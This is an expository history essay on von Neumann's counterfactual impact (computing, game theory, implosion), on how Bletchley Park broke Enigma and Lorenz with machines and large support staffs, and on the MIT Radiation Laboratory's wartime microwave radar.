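The first copies of the *First Draft* went to 24 people connected with the EDVAC project, according to History of Information's *Von Neumann Privately Circulates the First Theoretical Description of a Stored-Program Computer*. Goldstine then sent it to many more people in the United States and Britain without telling von Neumann. Only von Neumann's name was on it, so he got the credit and Eckert and Mauchly were very angry. Its circulation also cost them money, because in 1947 the Army's lawyers decided that the *First Draft* counted as a publication and it was too late to patent the ideas in it.

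That was bad for Eckert and Mauchly, who had founded a computer company, but good for other computer builders. Von Neumann started a computer project at Princeton and published detailed reports on the machine's design and on how to write programs. Haigh and Priestley say early builders relied more directly on these reports and on a 1946 lecture course in Pennsylvania than on the *First Draft*. Los Alamos, the University of Illinois and laboratories as far away as Sweden, Israel and Australia built versions of the Princeton machine.

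The free reports saved other groups a lot of design work, but building a reliable memory was still the hardest part. A small machine at Manchester, nicknamed the Baby, ran its first program on 21 June 1948. Its builders had built it mainly to test a new kind of memory, which held 32 words. EDSAC followed on 6 May 1949. Von Neumann had worked with the team that rewired ENIAC in early 1948 to run programs in the new style, and Haigh and colleagues found that ENIAC did so before the Baby. If the *First Draft* had appeared a year later, engineers would still have spent much of that year struggling with memory, so the first working computers might not have been delayed much.

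### Game theory

Von Neumann proved his theorem about games much earlier, while he was still in Germany. It concerns two-player games in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Suppose Anna and Ben each put down a coin, choosing heads or tails in secret. The table shows how many dollars Anna wins, with a minus sign when she pays Ben.

| | Ben plays heads | Ben plays tails |
|---|---|---|
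| Anna plays heads | 3 | −2 |
| Anna plays tails | −2 | 1 |

The game looks fair, since Anna's two possible wins add up to $4 and so do her two possible losses. If she always plays the same side, Ben will notice and win $2 every time. If Ben always plays tails, Anna will notice and win $1 every time, and if he always plays heads, she will win $3. So by sticking to one choice, Anna can guarantee only that she loses no more than $2 a round, and Ben that he loses no more than $1. Between those limits, it isn't obvious what a sensible player should expect.

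The gap closes if they choose at random. If Anna plays heads with probability p, her average result is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, when Ben plays heads, and −2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 3p, when he plays tails. Increasing p improves the first result and worsens the second, so her worst case is best when the two are equal. That happens at p = 3/8, where both are −1/8, an average loss of 12.5 cents a round whatever Ben does.

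The same calculation for Ben also gives heads three times in eight, and it guarantees him an average win of 12.5 cents, whatever Anna does. Neither can do better against a good opponent, so the game was unfair all along. In 1928 von Neumann proved that the gap closes in every game of this kind, as long as each player has a finite number of choices:

max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q)

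In this statement of the minimax theorem, p and q are the probabilities with which the two players make their choices, and E is the first player's average winnings. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the least the second player can hold her to.

#### Borel's head start

The French mathematician Émile Borel had introduced random choice of this kind in 1921. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes one game he solved, in which two players divide equal forces among three battlefields. He also showed that a symmetrical game has a solution if each player has three choices, and later proved the same for five. But he suspected that larger games might have none, and by 1926 he had left the question open.

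Von Neumann said he learned of Borel's papers only while correcting the proofs of his own. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, finds this believable. Von Neumann presented the minimax theorem at Göttingen in December 1926 and submitted his paper in July 1927, but did not send a short announcement to Paris until May 1928. The timing suggests he had only just discovered that he had a rival. Borel presented the announcement to the French Academy of Sciences.

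Twenty-five years later another French mathematician, Maurice Fréchet, called Borel the true founder of game theory. He said von Neumann had "simply entered an open door", because the theorem follows easily from older results about linear inequalities. Von Neumann was furious. He replied that without the theorem there could be no theory of games, and that the connection with inequalities looked obvious only in hindsight.

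Kjeldsen shows that he was right about hindsight. In a 1937 paper on economic growth, von Neumann called the connection odd. Jean Ville, a young French mathematician, published the first simple proof based on inequalities in 1938, in a volume of Borel's treatise on probability. Borel's chapter on games in the same volume does not mention the theorem. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern found Ville's proof by chance in the Princeton library, and he and von Neumann adapted it for the book they were writing.

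Kjeldsen also gives an example of a theorem that had little effect when nobody saw a use for it. In 1950 Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published a result about finding the best solution under constraints, which immediately launched the field of nonlinear programming. William Karush had proved a similar result 11 years earlier in an unpublished master's thesis. Fritz John, one of the refugees Richard Courant had helped, also had a version but had trouble publishing it.

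The minimax theorem might have had the same fate. The mathematical tools were old and Ville could clearly use them, but he already knew the theorem was true when he set out to prove it. Multiple discovery is common when many people are searching for the same thing, but very few people were working on games. Even von Neumann largely left the subject alone for more than a decade, and hardly anyone else took it up in the meantime.

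#### The 1944 book and what it lacked

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944, expanded game theory from a single theorem into a field of study. It covered games with any number of players, mostly by analysing which groups of them would form alliances. It also gave conditions under which a person choosing between gambles behaves as if maximising the average of some numerical value, although the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out a similar theory in 1926.

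For players who cannot make binding agreements, the book solved only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, according to the HET Website, a history of economic thought. That leaves out most of economics. For example, two shops on the same street can both make money, or they can ruin each other in a price war.

John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, filled the gap in 1950. He defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. He proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random. In a two-player game where one wins what the other loses, his result gives von Neumann's minimax theorem.

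According to Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, von Neumann dismissed Nash's result as just another fixed-point theorem. The proof did use a fixed-point theorem, by Shizuo Kakutani, that simplified one from von Neumann's own paper on economic growth. But von Neumann missed the importance of Nash's equilibrium, which became the central idea of game theory and which economists use far more than anything in the 1944 book. John Harsanyi later extended it to players who don't know one another's aims, and Reinhard Selten used it to distinguish credible threats from bluffs. Nash, Harsanyi and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics.

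### Implosion at Los Alamos

Von Neumann's best-known contribution to the atomic bomb was to implosion, the use of conventional explosives to compress fissile material until it explodes. He did not propose it. An early form of the idea came up at a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, and *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) does not list him among those present. Most of the physicists at the conference preferred a simpler design, the gun. At Los Alamos, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer kept implosion under study in 1943 with a small programme of experiments.

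Von Neumann, already an expert on explosions and shock waves, visited that autumn as a consultant. He argued that a much more powerful version of Neddermeyer's method would need less fissile material than the gun. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, says the laboratory's leaders took implosion more seriously as a result. In the summer of 1944, experiments showed that the gun would not work with plutonium, and the laboratory had to reorganise around implosion. By then it had been working seriously on the theory for about six months.

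Other people did most of the work on implosion. Von Neumann proposed the first method for calculating an implosion numerically, but in February 1944 the theorists adopted one from Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team. Both methods had weaknesses, and the two men improved them with several colleagues. Von Neumann led no group, while the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists Peierls as the group leader for implosion theory and the chemist George Kistiakowsky as the group leader for explosives. Hans Bethe, who led all the theorists, wrote in 1949 that Peierls had directed all the difficult theoretical work on implosion and done a very large part of it himself.

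Chadwick and Chadwick (2021), in *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?*, used patent files and old interviews to work out who devised the version the laboratory finally tested. They give most of the credit to Robert Christy, a young member of Peierls's group. Von Neumann had described some related ideas in a 1943 patent application, but not this design. He shares credit with Neddermeyer and the British physicist James Tuck for an important idea about how to arrange the explosives.

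The calculations also took a lot of ordinary skill. At first a group of people, mostly women, did the laboratory's arithmetic on desk calculators. When IBM punched-card machines arrived in the spring of 1944, Naomi Livesay was the only person on the site with formal training in using them. The first implosion problem took three months. Then Richard Feynman got permission to tell the soldiers who ran the machines what the work was for, and they began suggesting improvements, such as colour-coding the cards to run two or three problems at once. According to Lewis, this did much to cut the time per problem to about three weeks.

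Without von Neumann, Los Alamos would still have had Bethe, Peierls, Edward Teller and Neddermeyer, and it would still have had to turn to implosion in the summer of 1944. But it would probably have started with only Neddermeyer's small experiments and much less theory. Von Neumann's main contribution may have been to persuade the laboratory's leaders early that implosion was worth pursuing, which Neddermeyer had not managed to do.

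### Two mistakes

Von Neumann's classic 1932 book on quantum mechanics contains a famous error. Some physicists hoped that unknown properties of each particle, called hidden variables, determine in advance the results that quantum mechanics predicts only as probabilities. Von Neumann mistakenly claimed to have proved that no such theory could agree with quantum mechanics.

The mistake is easy to see with an electron's spin. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1. Call the spins along two perpendicular directions x and z. Physicists can also measure x + z by tilting the apparatus to 45 degrees, and they always get +√2 or −√2. Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If hidden variables fixed every result in advance, each average would simply be the fixed result, so the value of x + z would have to equal the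 value of x plus the value of z. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, not ±√2, so his assumption seems to make hidden variables impossible.

The assumption is correct for large numbers of electrons in the same quantum state. But it need not hold for electrons that also share the same hidden variables, because nobody can measure x, z and x + z on one electron at the same time. Grete Hermann, a philosopher who had done her doctorate in mathematics under Emmy Noether, published this objection in 1935. Physicists almost completely ignored her for nearly 30 years, according to *Grete Hermann* (2008), and went on citing the proof. In 1952 David Bohm produced a working theory with hidden variables. John Bell, who did not know of Hermann's paper, published the same objection in 1966.

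The philosophers Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks defend von Neumann by arguing that his rule about the averages of sums only defined what x + z means, so it could not be a false assumption. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of his assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule is a separate claim that could be false. Their reply seems right, and it makes the oversight surprising in such a careful mathematician. His reputation may have discouraged others from looking for hidden variables, although few physicists in the 1930s wanted to look for them.

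Von Neumann helped make computer weather forecasting work, but his hope of controlling the weather failed. He chose forecasting as a major project for the Princeton computer, and in 1950 he, Jule Charney and Ragnar Fjørtoft published the first computer forecasts, calculated on ENIAC. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a lecture from about 1950 in which von Neumann said that computers would predict the atmosphere where it was stable, and that people would control it with small, well-timed pushes where it was unstable. In a 1955 essay for *Fortune*, he expected deliberate changes to the climate within a few decades and suggested that colouring polar ice could melt it.

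In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed with a simple model of moving air that tiny differences at the start can grow until two forecasts have nothing in common. Nobody can steer a storm with a small push, because that would require knowing the state of the air far more accurately than anyone can measure it. Forecasts, however, have improved enormously since von Neumann's time.

### How much later without him

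The estimates below are judgements, not measurements, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| | Who would probably have done it | Delay without von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| First working stored-program computer | Eckert and Mauchly, or one of the British groups | Up to 1 year |
| A common design that many laboratories used | The same groups, more slowly | 2 to 4 years |
| Minimax theorem | Borel, Ville or another mathematician | 5 to 10 years |
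| Game theory as a field | Nobody obvious | About 10 years |
| Plutonium bomb | Peierls, Bethe, Teller and Neddermeyer | 3 to 9 months |
| Uranium bomb | It did not depend on implosion | None |

Without von Neumann, the estimated delay is longer for a common computer design than for the first machine, because Eckert and Mauchly would probably have patented their ideas and kept the details within their company. The estimated delay is longest for game theory because so few other people were interested in it. Nash might have invented his equilibrium anyway, but he took up the subject at Princeton, where von Neumann had made it respectable.

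None of these delays is very long, but replacing von Neumann would have taken at least half a dozen very able people in three fields. This fits Robert Merton's view that a genius does the work of many other scientists. The delay to the plutonium bomb is among the shortest in the table but might have mattered most. Japan announced its surrender 30 days after the first test, so even a two-month delay might have meant that the war ended before anyone could use the weapon.

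## How Bletchley Park combined mathematicians with machines

Britain's codebreaking agency moved to Bletchley Park, a country house fifty miles north of London, in August 1939. Its best-known task was reading German military messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. A few weeks before the move, Poland's cipher bureau had given it a copy of the machine and explained how three Polish mathematicians had been reading German messages since 1933. During the war the agency grew from about 200 people to about 9,000. Its leading mathematicians arrived early, so we can see fairly clearly what they could do alone and where they had to wait for equipment and staff.

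### The Enigma machine

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps instead of paper. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three differently wired wheels called rotors. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by another route and through the plugboard again, lighting a lamp that showed the enciphered letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so typing the same letter twice usually gave two different results. Anyone with a machine set up the same way could type in the enciphered text and read the original from the lamps.

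By the start of the war, the German army and air force used three rotors from a set of five, in any order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rotor orders. Each rotor had 26 positions, so three had 26³ = 17,576. Together that makes 1,054,560 settings. A clerk trying one a minute, day and night, would have finished in two years. But the plugboard had ten cables, which swapped 20 letters in pairs and left six alone, and the number of ways to connect them is

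26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴

The total is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, and the same clerk would have needed 300 trillion years.

Almost all of that number comes from the plugboard, the simplest part of the machine. The rotors moved, but the plugboard made the same swaps all day. The Poles and then the British found ways to leave it out of the search.

### The Polish mathematicians

Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked for the German cipher agency, sold Enigma instructions and lists of daily settings to French intelligence, which shared them with Poland. The documents did not include the rotor wiring (Wilcox, 2024, *Solving the Enigma*).

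 Marian Rejewski, the ablest of the three Poles, worked out the wiring at the end of 1932, when he was 27.

Rejewski exploited a German mistake. Each operator chose a three-letter starting position for his message and enciphered it twice at the beginning, to guard against transmission errors. All the operators did this from the same rotor position on a given day. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same letter. If one message had D first and V fourth, a second had V and P, and a third had P and F, Rejewski could write the chain D–V–P–F and continue until it came back to D. According to Welchman's *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* (1986), about 60 messages gave him all the chains for a day. The plugboard changed which letters appeared in the chains but not the chains' lengths, which depended only on the rotors.

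In 1932, the main obstacle to working out Enigma's wiring was finding someone like Rejewski. His equations had too many unknowns until his superiors showed him Schmidt's lists. He also had to guess the order in which the keyboard's wires met the rotors, and he correctly guessed that it was alphabetical. Dilly Knox, one of Britain's best codebreakers, was stuck on this in 1939, and it was the first thing he asked the Poles about. Wilcox writes that the British had never tried alphabetical order. The French had Schmidt's documents first, but their codebreakers do not seem to have attempted the problem.

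By the end of 1938, the Polish mathematicians breaking Enigma were short of equipment. At first the Germans used only three rotors, which could be arranged in six orders, giving 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 settings. The Poles built a machine to catalogue the chain lengths for all of them, and with the catalogue they could usually find a day's settings in 10 to 20 minutes. In September 1938 the Germans let each operator choose his own rotor position for the double encipherment. Within a week or two Rejewski had designed a new machine, the bomba, and his colleague Henryk Zygalski had devised a method using perforated sheets. That December the Germans added two more rotors, raising the number of orders from six to 60. Rejewski's team recovered the new wiring too, but they needed either 54 more bombas or 58 more sets of sheets, and they were cutting the roughly one thousand holes in each sheet with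 razor blades. Without this equipment, the same three mathematicians could no longer read most of the traffic.

Bletchley had the staff to make the sheets and used them from January 1940. In May the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, which made the sheets useless.

### Turing's bombe

Alan Turing had already begun designing a machine that did not depend on how the Germans sent their starting positions. It relied on a crib, a guess at some of the words in a message. Military messages were full of stock phrases, which made guessing easier. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so codebreakers could slide a crib along the enciphered message and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself.

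Suppose the message begins ETW and the codebreaker thinks this stands for WET, the start of *Wetter*, the German for "weather". Turing's machine, the bombe, would test one rotor setting as follows:

1. Assume that the plugboard swaps W with A. When the operator typed W, the current entered the rotors at A. Suppose that at this setting it came out at K. The lamp showed E, so the plugboard must swap K with E.
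2. The operator then typed E, so the current entered at K. If it came out at Q, the plugboard must swap Q with T, the next letter of the message.
3. The operator then typed T, so the current entered at Q. If it came out at F, the plugboard must swap F with W. But the first step assumed that it swaps W with A, and it can't do both.

The assumption is therefore wrong at this setting. The bombe fed the new result, F, back into the same circuit, which produced another contradiction, and the process repeated. At a wrong setting the current usually reached all 26 letters almost instantly, which meant that W had no possible partner. Turing's single electrical test had then ruled out all 150 trillion plugboard arrangements for that setting. When the current failed to reach every letter, the machine stopped and an operator wrote down the setting for further checks.

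A single loop like W–E–T–W lets through about one wrong assumption in 26, so a crib needed several loops to be useful. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, found a way to reduce the number needed. If the plugboard swaps E with K, it also swaps K with E. Welchman added a board of wires that applied this rule to every pair of letters at once, so each deduction led to others and exposed wrong settings sooner. He had earlier reinvented Zygalski's sheets without knowing they existed.

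Harold Keen, an engineer at the British Tabulating Machine Company, turned these ideas into the bombe, a one-ton machine. The first bombe with Welchman's board arrived in August 1940. Figures in Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* imply that a bombe took about 17 minutes to test one rotor order, or 17 hours for all 60.

A bombe cost £7,500 in late 1940, enough to pay almost 19 junior codebreakers for a year at the top of their pay scale, according to *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (Smith, 2014). Smith describes an agency that turned to machines only when a crisis forced it to. The bombe's main supporters were Edward Travis, a naval officer, and Frank Birch, a historian, so the mathematicians did not mechanise Bletchley by themselves.

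### Lorenz and Colossus

The German army used the Lorenz machine to encipher teleprinter messages between Berlin and its senior commanders. A teleprinter represents each character as five pulses, each on or off. The machine used twelve wheels to generate a stream of seemingly random characters, which it combined with the message.

On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice from the same starting point, with small changes in the wording. John Tiltman, an experienced codebreaker, used the differences to recover both versions and the stream that had hidden them. Bill Tutte, a 24-year-old who had studied chemistry before mathematics, then looked for what had produced the stream. He wrote the first pulse of each character in rows of different lengths, looking for repeating patterns, and found signs of a wheel with 41 positions. By early 1942 he and his colleagues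 had deduced the structure of the whole machine, which none of them saw until 1945.

Reading the messages regularly also required finding where the wheels had started. Five of them alone could start in 41 × 31 × 29 × 26 × 23, or about 22 million, combinations of positions. Tutte found a way to test the first two wheels separately, which left only 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations to try. His test counted how often changes in the message's first two pulses matched the changes that those wheels would have caused. A wrong combination matched about half the time and the right one about 55 per cent of the time. In a message of 4,000 characters, the right combination would produce about 2,200 matches, while the highest-scoring wrong one would usually produce only about 2,100.

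A person making one comparison a second would have needed two months for a single message. The first machine built to make these comparisons ran two paper tapes side by side, and they kept slipping out of step. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, replaced one tape with electronic circuits containing about 1,600 valves. He knew from his work on telephone exchanges that valves were reliable if left switched on, though many people expected so many to fail constantly. His machine, Colossus, began work at Bletchley in early 1944 and read 5,000 characters a second, cutting the two months to 17 minutes. It was running long before ENIAC, but it was specialised for codebreaking and could not handle general calculations.

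Flowers also wanted to use valves in a new kind of bombe, but Welchman called the arguments for valves "very weak indeed". Welchman may have been right about bombes, whose main problems were mechanical. But Bletchley needed both Flowers's knowledge of valves and Tutte's mathematics, and few people had either.

### Clerks, typists and operators

In the autumn of 1939, Welchman saw that finding one day's settings would make every message sent with them readable, and there were already hundreds a day. Handling that many required an organisation more like a factory than a room of puzzle-solvers. Radio operators at intercept stations such as Chatham and Chicksands took down the messages, and the codebreakers told them which frequencies mattered most. Once the settings were known, typists deciphered the messages, translators put them into English, and clerks recorded names, units and places on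 cards. The cards helped analysts understand later messages and codebreakers guess new cribs.

| | Staff | Bombe runs during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 674 in December | 273 |
| 1941 | 1,584 by March 1942 | 1,344 |
| 1942 | 3,116 in December | 4,655 |
| 1943 | 6,864 in December | 9,193 |
| 1944 | About 9,000 by early 1945 | 15,303 |

About three-quarters of the staff were women. At the end of the war the section that ran the bombes had 1,676 women, mostly from the Women's Royal Naval Service, and 256 men. British factories built about 200 bombes and the US Navy's contractor about 125. The section that used Colossus had ten of the machines by the end of the war, along with 26 codebreakers, 28 engineers and 273 women from the naval service.

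In October 1941 Bletchley Park was badly short of support staff. Turing, Welchman and two colleagues, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, bypassed their superiors and wrote to Winston Churchill. A shortage of clerks was delaying the naval settings by at least twelve hours every day, and some air force messages from the Middle East had gone undeciphered since May because there were too few typists. They asked for about twenty clerks, about twenty typists and some women from the naval service to test the bombes' results. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* reproduces Churchill's order to his military assistant: "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority".

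Some of the best codebreakers in the world were losing half a day every day because they lacked a few dozen clerks. Another typist would have helped them much more than another mathematician of Turing's ability. Milner-Barry recalled, in the introduction to Turing, Welchman and colleagues' *Letter to Winston Churchill (1941)* (2004), that "the rough ways began miraculously to be made smooth" almost immediately after the letter was sent. Staff numbers grew faster afterwards, though a reorganisation in February 1942, which put Travis in charge, probably helped too.

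### The U-boat blackout of 1942

Naval Enigma was harder to break than the army's. The navy chose its three rotors from eight, giving 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders, and used a codebook to hide the starting positions. Turing took it on when almost everyone else thought it hopeless. He devised a statistical method that reduced the number of rotor orders the bombes had to test. Even so, Bletchley began reading the messages promptly only in June 1941, after the Royal Navy had captured settings from German weather ships.

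On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of positions by 26. Bletchley already knew the new rotor's wiring because of a German operator's mistake. But the Germans had also changed the codebook for short weather reports, which had been a main source of cribs. For over ten months Bletchley read almost none of the U-boats' Atlantic messages.

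Smith estimates that finding one day's settings could have taken 150 days of bombe time. Bletchley had twelve bombes, so even using all of them, it could have taken about two weeks. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, blames the blackout on the shortage of machines, while Erskine stresses the lost codebook. Bletchley needed both the bombes and the codebook, because the codebook supplied cribs and a bombe could not test settings without one.

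On 30 October 1942 Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier climbed into U-559 as it was sinking in the Mediterranean. They handed out the new weather codebook but drowned when the submarine went down. Bletchley used cribs from the codebook to discover that U-boats set the fourth rotor to a neutral position when they sent weather reports, so the old bombes could break those messages. Searching 60 rotor orders took 17 hours instead of 442. On 13 December Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats.

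Another change of codebook in March 1943 caused a shorter blackout, and some settings that summer still took up to 26 days to find. From September Bletchley usually found them within 24 hours, thanks to fast four-rotor bombes. American factories had built 75 of the 95 available at the end of the year. Turing had visited the factory in Ohio and been unimpressed by the design.

The blackout is good evidence that talent was not the limiting factor in 1942. Turing, Alexander and their colleagues were as able in November as in January, and were still reading other German naval messages. Erskine thinks they could not have broken the U-boat cipher before June 1943, if then, without the captured books. But the books were useful only because Bletchley had people who could spot the neutral rotor and had bombes to exploit it.

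Alexander later wrote of the naval section that "if anyone was indispensable to Hut 8 it was Turing", as quoted in Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*. Yet Turing left for the United States in November 1942, and the section broke the U-boat cipher a month later under Alexander. Turing had been very hard to replace before the methods existed, but became much easier to replace once others had learned them.

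### How much Bletchley shortened the war

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, argued that Bletchley's work shortened the war but did not win it. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) says that decrypts alone kept the German general Erwin Rommel out of Cairo in the summer of 1942. Losing Egypt would have delayed victory in the Mediterranean by at least a year. More successful U-boat attacks would have delayed the build-up for the Normandy landings, and he thought the landings might have had to wait until 1946. Lorenz messages helped with the landings by revealing much about where German divisions were.

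Hinsley's estimates of how many years Bletchley took off the war vary. According to the British Academy's memoir of him, he said that without Bletchley the war would certainly have lasted one more year and perhaps two. The BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* attributes a figure of two to four years to the official history. In the same article, John Ferris, the authorised historian of Bletchley's successor agency, accepts that Bletchley hastened victory but doubts that it did so by as much as some estimates suggest. He points out that Germany had the better of the intelligence war at first because British ciphers were so poor.

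The evidence from the Atlantic supports both men. U-boats sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months before July 1941 and 120,000 a month in the rest of the year, when Bletchley was reading their messages and convoys could avoid them. But Germany also moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean during those months. In March 1943 shipping losses were very high again, even though Bletchley had broken back into the cipher, because there were too many U-boats to avoid. The Allies drove them from the North Atlantic in May, before the four-rotor bombes entered service, with more escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar, as well as decrypts.

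Intelligence was also of little use without forces that could act on it. In May 1941 Bletchley supplied the full German plan for invading Crete, but the defenders still lost the island. Hinsley himself credits the victory at El Alamein in 1942 more to a British advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft than to intelligence.

The higher estimates are also a problem because four more years would have extended the war in Europe to 1949, yet the Soviet army had been advancing since 1943 and the United States had atomic bombs by August 1945. Hinsley acknowledged that he could not say how either would have affected a longer war. A delay of some months to a year seems much easier to defend, and in 1944 and 1945 even a few more months of war would have killed an enormous number of people.

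## How the MIT Radiation Laboratory turned one device into working radar

The radar that helped drive the U-boats from the North Atlantic in May 1943 depended on the cavity magnetron, a new kind of radio valve. John Randall and Harry Boot, British physicists at the University of Birmingham, built the first one in February 1940. That September a British mission took a magnetron to the United States, and within weeks American scientists were setting up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop radar that used it. The Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, designed about half of the radar, by value, that the United States bought during the war.

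### Why short waves mattered

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. An echo that returns after 100 microseconds comes from an object 15 kilometres away. Finding the object's direction is harder, because the antenna has to concentrate the waves into a narrow beam. The width of the beam in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna:

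beam width ≈ λ / D

The US Army's first radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns used waves about 1.5 metres long. At that wavelength, the formula gives a beam width of 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees, for a dish one metre wide. With 10-centimetre waves, the same dish produces a beam of about 6 degrees. Getting a beam that narrow from 1.5-metre waves would take an antenna 15 metres wide, far too big for a night fighter.

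British, German and American engineers understood this in the 1930s, but they could not generate short waves with enough power. The US Army concentrated on microwaves for several years, but its sets could detect a ship at only 3,000 feet, and by 1936 the Army had given up. The best American valve for 10-centimetre waves, the klystron, produced about one watt.

In a cavity magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle past a ring of hollows in a metal block, and radio waves build up in the hollows much as sound builds up in a whistle. The British magnetron produced about 15,000 watts when Bell Labs tested it. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a 15,000-watt radar has about 11 times the range of a one-watt radar, if nothing else changes.

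### From a lunch in Boston to a working radar

Henry Tizard, a British scientific adviser, led the mission that brought the magnetron to America. Britain offered its secrets in return for help from American industry. The US Army and Navy allowed the exchange but expected to learn little about radar.

American civilians took charge of the magnetron. In June 1940 President Roosevelt had created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and a year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Alfred Loomis, a lawyer who ran a private physics laboratory, headed the NDRC's Microwave Committee. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a descendant of the Rad Lab, Loomis's committee and the British visitors planned the research programme in three weeks. The president of Bell Labs offered space for the laboratory in Manhattan,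 but Bush and Loomis wanted a university. MIT's president, Karl Compton, worried about the effect on his campus and had to be persuaded.

The US government had never paid for outside research on this scale. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, explain that Bush's agency invented a new kind of contract. It paid for research work instead of a promised result, and the two sides could amend it as the war changed. Universities recovered their costs, including overheads, but were not supposed to make a profit.

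Recruitment depended on personal contacts. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, turned down the job of director but persuaded many physicists to come. He looked for people who had built particle accelerators, because accelerators, like radar, need powerful high-frequency equipment. In October 1940 about 600 scientists attended a conference on nuclear physics in Boston, and Loomis and Compton recruited about two dozen of them over lunch. Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester became director, and Isidor Rabi came from Columbia. Five of the first twenty staff later won Nobel Prizes.

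The new staff gave themselves until early January to build a radar, though few knew anything about radar engineering. On 4 January 1941 they picked up echoes from buildings across the Charles River, using one antenna to send and another to receive. An aircraft had room for only one antenna, so the radar needed a switch to protect the delicate receiver from the outgoing pulse and then reconnect it within microseconds to catch the echo. Jim Lawson, a physicist and keen radio amateur, had a switch working by 10 January.

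### Components, systems and soldiers

At first the laboratory had seven groups, most of which handled one component each, such as antennas or receivers, and an eighth that put the parts together. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, DuBridge estimated that the laboratory would need 3,000 people, six times as many as it had. Edward Bowen, a British radar scientist, proposed splitting it into separate units for ground, ship and airborne radar, each making its own components. The component groups wanted to stay together because they learned from every system that used their parts. In March 1942 DuBridge created some divisions for components and others for complete systems. He and his committee picked the strongest scientists first and built the divisions around them.

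By August 1945 the laboratory had 3,897 employees, including 1,189 scientists and engineers. The rest were mechanics, draftsmen, technicians and clerks, and more than half of them were women. The laboratory kept growing even after two of its division heads left for the atomic bomb project in 1943.

Its scientists also worked closely with the people who would use the equipment. About fifty officers visited every day in early 1945, and around a hundred staff worked from a branch in England, repairing and improving sets at air bases. Requests from the armed services only partly set the Rad Lab's priorities, though Gross and Sampat describe OSRD's priorities as driven by the services' demands. DuBridge wrote that the lab tried to foresee what the services would need, and often had to work hard to persuade them to accept the result.

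The idea for the laboratory's landing system, for example, came from another group's test of an experimental radar for aiming guns. The physicist Luis Alvarez, who was also a pilot, watched the test on the roof in August 1941 and realised that a radar accurate enough to shoot down an aircraft could also guide one to a runway in fog. He might not have had the idea without seeing that test. His first attempt failed because the radar sometimes followed the aircraft's reflection in the ground, so he and Loomis designed a new version with narrower beams. Controllers used it to talk thousands of pilots down to a landing.

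### The SCR-584

The gun-laying radar that Alvarez saw became the SCR-584, probably the laboratory's best-known product. British and Canadian engineers planned to add microwaves to radars that operators steered by hand, but Louis Ridenour, Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport wanted their radar to follow an aircraft automatically.

Its six-foot dish had a beam at least 3 degrees wide, so pointing it at an aircraft would not give an accurate direction. Part of the antenna therefore spun, making the beam trace a narrow cone. If the aircraft was on the cone's axis, the echo stayed steady. If the aircraft was above the axis, the echo was strongest when the beam pointed upwards, and motors tilted the dish up until the echo was steady again.

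To save time, the group mounted the antenna on a gun turret that General Electric had designed for a bomber. Boston had too little air traffic for testing, so a Harvard geologist flew his own light aircraft around Cambridge as a target. On 31 May 1941 the radar tracked an aircraft automatically for the first time. In trials the following February its typical error was about 0.06 degrees, or roughly 10 metres for an aircraft 10 kilometres away. In April 1942 the Army ordered 1,256 sets.

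The laboratory had taken ten months to get from the rooftop test to an order, but another 22 months passed before the first sets reached combat, at Anzio in Italy, in February 1944. By this stage, another factory that understood the work would have helped more than another brilliant physicist, because manufacturers had to learn microwave techniques and an exact copy of a prototype often performed worse than the original. The unlikely suppliers included a maker of car locks, which provided parts for the metal pipes that carry microwaves.

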